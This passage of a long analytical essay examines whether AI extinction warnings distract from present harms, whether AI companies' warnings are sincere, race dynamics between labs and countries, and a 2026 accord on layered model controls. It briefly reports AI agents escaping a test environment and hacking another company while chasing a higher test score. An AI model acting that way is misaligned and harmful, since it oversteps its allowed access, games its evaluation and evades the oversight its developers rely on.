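The charge of treating superintelligence as inevitable applies better to executives who say they must build a dangerous machine before a rival does than to campaigners who want everyone to stop. The institute's text calls for an international halt or strict limits, which would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable. Governments also described AI as inevitable without being prompted by extinction warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found this description in policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. O'Sullivan's remedies include making developers demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. People who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence could support both.

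### What would have to be true

The distraction argument includes claims about several groups. Extinction stories might make the public less concerned about present harms. They might also reduce public concern about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as Richards and colleagues predicted when they wrote that people and institutions have finite attention. Or they might take up legislators' time and foundations' money without changing public opinion. The evidence for each claim is different, and a critic could be wrong about the public but right about governments.

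Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to set out the argument as a series of premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They found little evidence for the causal links. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They also noted that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks.

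One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The paper still concedes something to the critics. Someone worried about bias may want companies to remove prejudice from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent extinction. A regulator with a small staff would have to choose which concern to address.

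### Concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of whether extinction stories affect concern about present harms. Its three online experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

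In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read five about AI's harms to society today, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

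Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
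|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

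The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, the last four rows should show falls, but only one does. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, though the result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). That could be a real contrast effect, in which a biased hiring program seems less serious compared with human extinction.

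The larger June experiment did not replicate the fall found in May. Its estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall that large is unlikely among Americans like those in the sample. The June experiment included no Britons, so the effect in May could have come mainly from them.

Even people who had read the extinction headlines thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is strange if existential harm means extinction. A ten-point scale may not leave enough room to rate extinction above other very serious harms.

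Hoes and Gilardi concluded that worries about alarmist coverage of existential threats may be exaggerated. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems. Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written one of the first criticisms of the 2023 extinction statement, responded to the study by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because he saw people working on safety and people working on ethics benefiting from each other's efforts.

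The study is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction immediately makes people dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Participants saw five short texts in one sitting, and all took part before the book and petition of 2025 and the alarms of 2026. The ratings also measured what people believed about AI, not how much it troubled them, and someone can still believe that AI spreads misinformation while caring less about it.

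The ratings also let participants give every danger a 10, whereas a voter or donor has to put something first. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in the earlier rounds, but the article's test of distraction uses only the ratings. It doesn't test the critics' point about blame either, since someone could worry just as much about biased decisions after reading the headlines but blame the machine instead of the company.

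A better experiment would send people news about AI for several weeks, with a random half getting extinction stories and the rest getting other AI stories. Researchers would ask how much each harm worried them, then have them divide real money between a charity that fights discrimination by algorithms and one that works on extinction. They could also ask who should pay when an AI system injures someone. If the extinction stories reduced worry about present harms, that would be distraction. If they changed only how people divided the money, the critics would still have a good case, because charities depend more on donations than on public worry.

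Experts, at least, show little sign of letting extinction displace their other concerns about AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the period from 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities, the top-ranked risk most similar to the extinction story, received 21.6%. However, the five-year horizon favours present harms, because many people who fear extinction expect it later.

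### Concern about other catastrophes

Polls about human extinction give a rough idea of what happens when one danger suddenly becomes more prominent. In January 2022, the polling company YouGov asked Britons which causes of human extinction they thought most likely, letting them pick up to three. Nuclear war got 43%, climate change 42% and a pandemic 30%. The figure for a pandemic had been 27% in 2016, so it had barely changed after two years of COVID-19. Such a small rise is hard to explain if people judge a danger only by how easily examples come to mind.

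Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, and Vladimir Putin's threats renewed fears of nuclear war. When YouGov asked again, 61% picked nuclear war, up 18 points, while climate change went from 42% to 41%. The other causes also barely changed. Since the war had so little effect on the share who picked climate change, a few open letters about AI seem unlikely to reduce it.

But the poll's format limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Someone who had picked only climate change in January could add nuclear war without dropping anything, while someone who had already used all three picks would have to drop one. If everybody had used all three both times, the other answers would have fallen by a total of 18 points. Spread evenly over nine other causes, that would be two points each, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The British data show that fear of nuclear war did not displace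 climate change in particular, but some displacement could be hidden among the less popular answers.

Picking a danger from a list doesn't show how much someone worries about it either. A respondent could worry constantly about nuclear war, stop thinking about climate change, and still pick both. YouGov also asked whether the government should prepare for each danger, and people didn't have to choose between them because they could say yes to all. Between 2016 and January 2022, support for plans against robots or AI rose from 27% to 43%, while support rose by 11 points for pandemic plans and by six for climate plans. After the invasion of Ukraine, support for nuclear plans rose from 79% to 87%. Concern about several dangers can evidently grow at once, at least when saying yes requires no trade-off. Other polls that make people rank the risks more directly are a better guide to priority.

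COVID-19 was a much better test of the finite pool of worry, because it frightened almost everyone and had little to do with the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious climate change seemed, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. During a lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% thought the reverse.

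People believed climate change was about as serious as before the pandemic, but they talked about it less than half as much. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as worry about COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier summary of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reported the same pattern for terrorism, and also found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to worry more about the climate too. The researchers, including Elke Weber, who had proposed the finite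 pool of worry, suggested replacing it with a finite pool of attention.

The results from other countries are mostly similar. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), which used a long-running survey of German households, found that concern about the environment did not weaken during the pandemic and for a time grew stronger. In Norway, worry about climate change fell slightly during 2020, but not among the people who worried most about catching the virus, where a drop would be expected if one fear were replacing the other. Support for the original hypothesis comes mainly from the recession after 2008, when concern about climate change declined in Britain and the United States. But a recession may reduce support for climate policy by making the policy harder to afford, rather than by using up people's capacity for worry.

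Research during wartime has produced similar findings. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compared surveys across the European Union from January and autumn 2022, and found that fear of climate change had risen in 19 of the 27 member states. Europe had an exceptionally hot summer in between, which probably explains part of the rise.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a phone survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine in the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported the least impact. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a severe crisis makes people more alert to other threats. But they interviewed each person only once, so anxious people may simply have given high answers to both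 questions.

Worry therefore seems fairly robust, but willingness to pay may be less so. LMU's *Climate policy* (2024) described an experiment by Laura Seelkopf and colleagues on more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries. About 40% of those who read about the climate crisis supported a higher fuel tax. Among those also reminded of COVID-19 and the Russian invasion, support was about 30%, close to the level among people who read no message. The other crises seem to have crowded out climate as a priority, although the reminder of the invasion may also have made people think about their fuel bills. A German experiment that Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite found no drop in willingness to support climate action because of the war.

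None of these studies used warnings about AI. But COVID-19 and the invasion were real events that dominated the news for months, so they should have crowded out other worries more than a forecast would. Extinction stories are therefore unlikely to have reduced worry about climate change or nuclear war by much. They could still have drawn attention away from those dangers in newspapers and parliaments, which can cover only so many subjects.

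Asking people to rank dangers before and after a warning can't show whether the warning made them worry less about other dangers. *Paper Summary* outlines an experiment in which American and Dutch participants ranked possible causes of extinction, watched or read something about AI, then ranked the causes again. If AI rises in such a ranking, something else has to fall, even if people worry about it as much as before. Researchers could instead follow one group of people for a year, send extinction warnings to a random half, and ask everyone separately how likely each danger is, how much it worries them, and how much money should be spent on it. They could then check whether worry about nuclear war or pandemics fell among those who got the warnings, compared with those who didn't.

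### The attention of legislators and funders

The critics' argument is most plausible when applied to governments, but studies of ordinary people can't show whether extinction stories have captured governments' attention. A committee has a fixed number of hearings, and civil servants writing tests for future systems can't spend the same hours investigating biased ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Hoes and Gilardi leave these questions open, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

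O'Sullivan pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. O'Sullivan also cited Britain's taskforce on extreme risks, and noted that even the European Union's AI Act, which regulates present harms, has a section on systemic risks from the most general models.

Swoboda and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from some of the same evidence. They noted that the Biden order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, and that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Both readings of the Biden order are accurate, because it covered many present harms but its binding duties on companies focused more on future systems. Newsom's decisions are a clearer counterexample,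 because he could have favoured action on catastrophic risks but instead favoured action on a present harm.

Politicians have also sometimes accepted the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

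Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked for signs that attention and money had shifted after that spring's warnings. Grunewald works in AI governance, was writing for effective altruists, and disclosed being closer to people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms. The analysis is still the most detailed attempt to check the claim of distraction, and it includes some evidence against Grunewald's own side.

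After the warnings, people searched for most present harms, and for the researchers who study them, at least as often as before. Grunewald then estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright, and a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald called this weak evidence, because anything else that affected both kinds of search would distort the estimates.

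Grants to organisations that work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. Ford's support for DAIR went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms. The warnings may even have helped by making AI of every kind seem urgent. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so those made in August 2023 are weak evidence about the longer run, and groups focused on present harms could have gained money while losing influence.

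The best evidence for the critics in Grunewald's analysis is Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they weren't dismissing present harms, which they thought other international processes and national governments could handle better. That division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies do the work, but otherwise the summit is an example of the distraction the critics fear.

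To settle the question, researchers would have to look for what governments stopped doing. They could count the hours of hearings, the staff and the enforcement actions that governments devote to discrimination, surveillance and fraud by AI, then compare governments that extinction campaigners lobbied early with similar ones they lobbied later. The critics would be right if the hours or enforcement actions fell, or grew more slowly than in governments that campaigners had not yet reached. A falling share of hearings would not be enough, because the total could be growing. A campaign group willing to risk an unwelcome result could provide a stronger test by briefing a randomly chosen half of a legislature about extinction. Researchers could then see whether those members sponsored fewer bills on present harms than the rest.

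## Whether company warnings are sincere, and how rivalry uses them

Many critics of extinction stories suspect that AI companies tell them to promote their products, since warning that a product might kill everyone also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. If executives don't believe their own warnings, nobody should count those warnings as evidence when ranking AI against other dangers. But several of the largest AI companies were started partly because their founders, before they had any products to promote, feared what somebody else would do with the technology.

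### Companies founded out of distrust

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a laboratory Elon Musk had invested in so that he could monitor its work. Around that time Musk began to argue about AI with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He described the quarrel in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult and that he had wanted to create the opposite of Google. The story helped his case, but the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, published a similar account in 2017.

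Emails from the time also show distrust of Google. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that, if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of nonprofit. They launched OpenAI that December. In 2016 Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be "really bad news" because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as Tom's Hardware reported.

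Musk soon became the object of the same fear. In 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit version of OpenAI, his colleague Ilya Sutskever agreed in an email to him that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship" (trial exhibit, The Tech Emails Files). Sutskever argued that, for the same reason, OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk left the board in 2018. Altman was later accused of betraying OpenAI's mission, and he responded in court that Musk had wanted to seize control of the company, according to Hairsine (2026) in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*.

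Dario Amodei and six other OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021. The investment firm InterCapital attributed their departure to differences over OpenAI's direction on safety. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic gave a safety reason for building the kind of systems it feared. It argued that the worst safety problems might appear only in the most capable systems, so people who wanted to solve those problems needed to have such systems.

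Musk registered a new company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause. He said that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. But biologists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments. At the trial he argued that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, but Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that he later acknowledged xAI was a for-profit company. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

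Each founder may have improved the odds that a careful company would finish first, but each also added a competitor. In the paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can cut corners on safety to finish sooner, and found that extra teams, and more hostility between them, can raise the risk of disaster. OpenAI's leaders saw the problem early and promised in the company's 2018 charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Anthropic's founders saw their company as such a project, and it has competed with OpenAI ever since.

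### Why a careful company might race

The argument for racing starts from Altman's premise that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one company does. Whoever builds it first may have great power over what happens next, and some developers are more careful than others, so a careful company should try to be first. Amodei calls a milder version of this argument a "race to the top". A company near the front can study the most capable systems and show that safety attracts customers, and its rivals then have to compete on safety too.

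Like the forecasts that O'Sullivan criticised, Altman's premise helps make itself true, because more companies join the race when they believe it. Any founder can also claim to be more careful, and few outsiders can check whether that is true.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, care only about avoiding a catastrophe, not about money. Each thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30% chance. If they work at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it wins. But each company that races adds five percentage points to the risk, because everyone has less time for safety work. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the risk of catastrophe as Alder sees it.

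| | Birch is careful | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 20% | 35% |
| Alder races | 15% | 30% |

Alder thinks that racing lowers the risk by five points whether or not Birch races, and Birch thinks the same with the roles reversed. Both therefore race and put the risk at 30%, although they agree that it would have been 20% if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Greed would add to the pressure to race, but two companies with only good motives would also race if they distrusted each other enough.

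How much distrust it takes to make a company race depends on how much risk haste adds. In this example, a company prefers to race if it thinks its rival's system is more dangerous than its own by more than ten percentage points, which is twice the risk that one racer adds. If Alder put the risk from Birch's system at 18% instead of 30%, it would choose to be careful whatever Birch did. Inspectors who could show each company that the other was nearly as careful might therefore end the race without requiring either to sacrifice anything. Loud claims that a rival is reckless would have the opposite effect. At least one of the companies in the table must be wrong, since they can't each be much safer than the other.

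Real companies can watch each other for years and respond if a rival speeds up, so cooperation is easier than in a single round. But having more than two companies makes it harder, and a company that expects the first superintelligence to decide the contest for good may not expect a later round when anyone could punish it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the company's reasoning much as in the example. He wrote that people there understood the stakes but believed "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

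### The same race between countries

In the American version of the argument, the United States takes Alder's place and China takes Birch's. Anthropic argued in a paper with two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules that govern it. According to Axios, Amodei wrote in January that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him, and named China as the country most likely to surpass America's capabilities.

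Countries also distrust what a rival would do with a superintelligence that worked perfectly. Suppose an American official thinks that either country's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, but that a Chinese one would bring another 40% chance of permanent dictatorship. By the rule above, that official would prefer caution only if haste added more than 20 percentage points of risk per racer. An official in Beijing could fill in the table with the countries reversed. Unlike companies, governments also have no authority above them that could make both sides slow down at once.

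The argument for racing weakens as the danger of losing control grows. If nobody can control a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it doesn't matter which country builds it, and winning the race only brings the disaster sooner. Someone who warns of extinction and also wants to win must think that AI could kill everyone but that the right developer could probably prevent it. This view is coherent, and probably Amodei's, but it is narrower than either the warning or the call to win suggests on its own.

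The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wants any slowdown to be combined with restrictions on advanced chips and better protection against theft of models, so that China does not overtake the United States. A country that is two years ahead can spend one year on safety and still be ahead. But the restrictions may also convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race, and The Decoder described his June 2026 policy essay, with its alliance of democracies against autocracies, as Cold War logic. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), some experts proposed a treaty like those on nuclear arms instead, in which each side accepts limits and can check the other's compliance. Large data centres are relatively easy to find because they need so many chips and so much electricity, but it is harder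 to check what people run inside them.

### The case that warnings are marketing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear of misuse. Some researchers complained that this was a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later without any obvious disaster. Critics have made the same complaint ever since. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, listed the usual suspicions that technology leaders use dire predictions to advertise what their products can do, to present themselves as the best stewards of the technology, or to encourage regulation that benefits them.

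The suspicion that company warnings are advertising is most plausible for warnings about specific abilities, because the same fact can frighten a government and impress a customer. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. To a bank, this would have been both a warning about its own systems and a good reason to buy from Anthropic. It is harder to see what a customer gains from hearing that a future model might kill everyone, and makers of aircraft and drugs don't normally advertise that way.

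Rules that required expensive tests and audits could help incumbents, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for them and a new one may not be able to. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful AI. The next year, though, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill. The bill, which Governor Newsom eventually vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company hoping to burden small rivals had little reason to oppose a bill that exempted most of them. OpenAI's opposition better supports a different complaint, that companies support regulation in general but resist it when it is about to apply to them. Anthropic asked for amendments to the same bill and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

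The newest argument for doubting the companies' sincerity is the timing of their warnings. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its stock prospectus on June 1, 2026, and three days later called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In September, after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached their expected listings. She also pleaded with investors to avoid a company with such values. Her two remarks don't fit together well, since warnings that put investors off would be poor marketing for a listing.

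By the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations to investors in November, they had ordered about six times as many shares as were for sale, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. The warnings evidently did not prevent the listing, but this doesn't show that they attracted investors, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing extremely fast. The timing of the warnings also has an explanation besides the share sale. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a test, so executives would have had something new to warn about that summer even if nobody had been planning to sell shares.

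Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published on October 26, should be a better guide to its leaders' beliefs than a speech, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put its risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The length is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies routinely include such warnings for legal protection, as SpaceX did. Anthropic's wording of the largest risk is more informative. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", a condition that suits a company that sells itself as the responsible developer.

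The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is real and read the prospectus closely, had the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he objected that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played it down so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic said less about extinction to investors than its staff said to the public. That is hard to explain if the warnings were meant to sell shares, though they could still have been meant to impress customers or legislators.

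### The case that they are sincere

Many of the warnings came before there was anything to sell, so they could not have been promoting a chatbot. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In 2014, Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote one of the first technical papers on AI accidents in 2016, while working at Google.

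Private messages are usually stronger evidence of sincerity than public statements, because they aren't written to impress the public. But Altman's 2015 emails went to Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, and by February 2016 Altman was asking him for $20 million a year for three years. Both a sincere person and a good fundraiser would have written such emails. Musk had less reason to pretend, because he was providing the money.

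People who resign can lose money and damage their careers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Whatever Coxon gave up by leaving Anthropic, his departure gave the company no control over what he said next. He insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down in the press. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees are generally more worried. Employees can show that they are sincere by resigning, but they can only report on whether their bosses are.

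Over a thousand of those who stayed have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026), and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

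Signing the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down, and Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Altman said OpenAI had helped to word the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so its employees were hardly defying their employer. On the first day, 267 of the signatures were anonymous. Marketing is an unlikely motive for these signers because they got no publicity, though they also took no risk.

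Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had assigned. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

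1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The second step needs help from governments, partly because competitors may break antitrust law if they agree to hold back products. For Alder and Birch, the evaluators would reduce distrust and the agreements would end the race.

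Amodei also explained that he had not supported slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he thought researchers would have wasted the extra time. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's interests. The company was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023, and by 2026 it was one of the leaders, who have the most to gain if everyone slows down together. Amodei wrote that companies should pursue self-improving AI "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic presented such AI as the core of its business plan and said the company would lose to rivals without it.

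OpenAI's decision not to go public this year is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first seemed. Altman told Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, that "given everything happening with safety" this would be an "ill-advised moment" to sell shares. But Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that the listing had been expected in 2027 for months. In June, the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, and before that, it was doubt about whether the company would be ready. Safety may also have been a real reason, but Altman gave up little by citing it for a delay he already had other reasons to want.

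### Which acts would tell belief from interest

Motives can be mixed without anyone lying. People who fear AI are especially likely to found a safety company, and once they own shares in it, their belief that they are more careful than their rivals is both sincere and profitable. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, at an assumed price of $74, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges aren't binding. Warnings also help a company recruit. The State of AI reported that Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, so even a warning written for publicity can attract employees who sincerely believe it.

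A good test of sincerity is an action that a company would take if it believed its own warnings and wouldn't take otherwise. Critics most often ask a company to slow down even if its rivals don't, but this is a poor test because a sincere company may keep racing too. In the example, Alder does so even though it fears catastrophe more than anything. A company that keeps up with its rivals may therefore be insincere, or it may believe the race argument.

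Whether a company keeps a promise after it becomes expensive is more revealing, and Anthropic's record here is mixed. It limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, and told investors that this might have cost it revenue. In early 2026 it refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, which cost it a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It was willing to lose money on principle, though the principle concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than extinction. At about the same time, it removed from its safety policy the promise to stop development if its models became too capable for it to control. This was the promise closest to the extinction warnings, and Anthropic dropped it before it had led to any pause. The company knew about its rivals when it made the promise, which weakens the possible defence that pausing alone would only have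 let them overtake it.

Political spending is another test of whether the warnings are sincere. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group formed in 2025 to fight strict AI rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports safeguards. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous models, which could include his own company's. If he still supports such a law when officials are about to use it on Claude, his warnings will be hard to dismiss as marketing.

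A binding agreement to slow down together would be the most direct test of whether companies believe their own warnings. But companies acting as a cartel would also want one, because agreeing to compete less would let them spend less and charge more. The terms would have to remove that incentive, for example by applying first to whichever company was ahead and requiring it to move the computing power it saved into safety research instead of products. A company that believed its warnings should accept such terms, while one that only wanted protection from rivals would probably look for a reason to refuse.

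Even if we knew whether executives' warnings were sincere, we still wouldn't know how large the danger is, because a warning can be right or wrong whatever its motive. The warnings deserve some discount because executives stand to gain from them, but the case for taking extinction seriously never depended on them alone. Yoshua Bengio, who has no AI company to promote, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, have also warned of it.

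### The White House Accord and the new name

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

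The accord calls on companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
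3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary for now, and the signatories left open whether its measures should become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. When reporters asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said the executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal.

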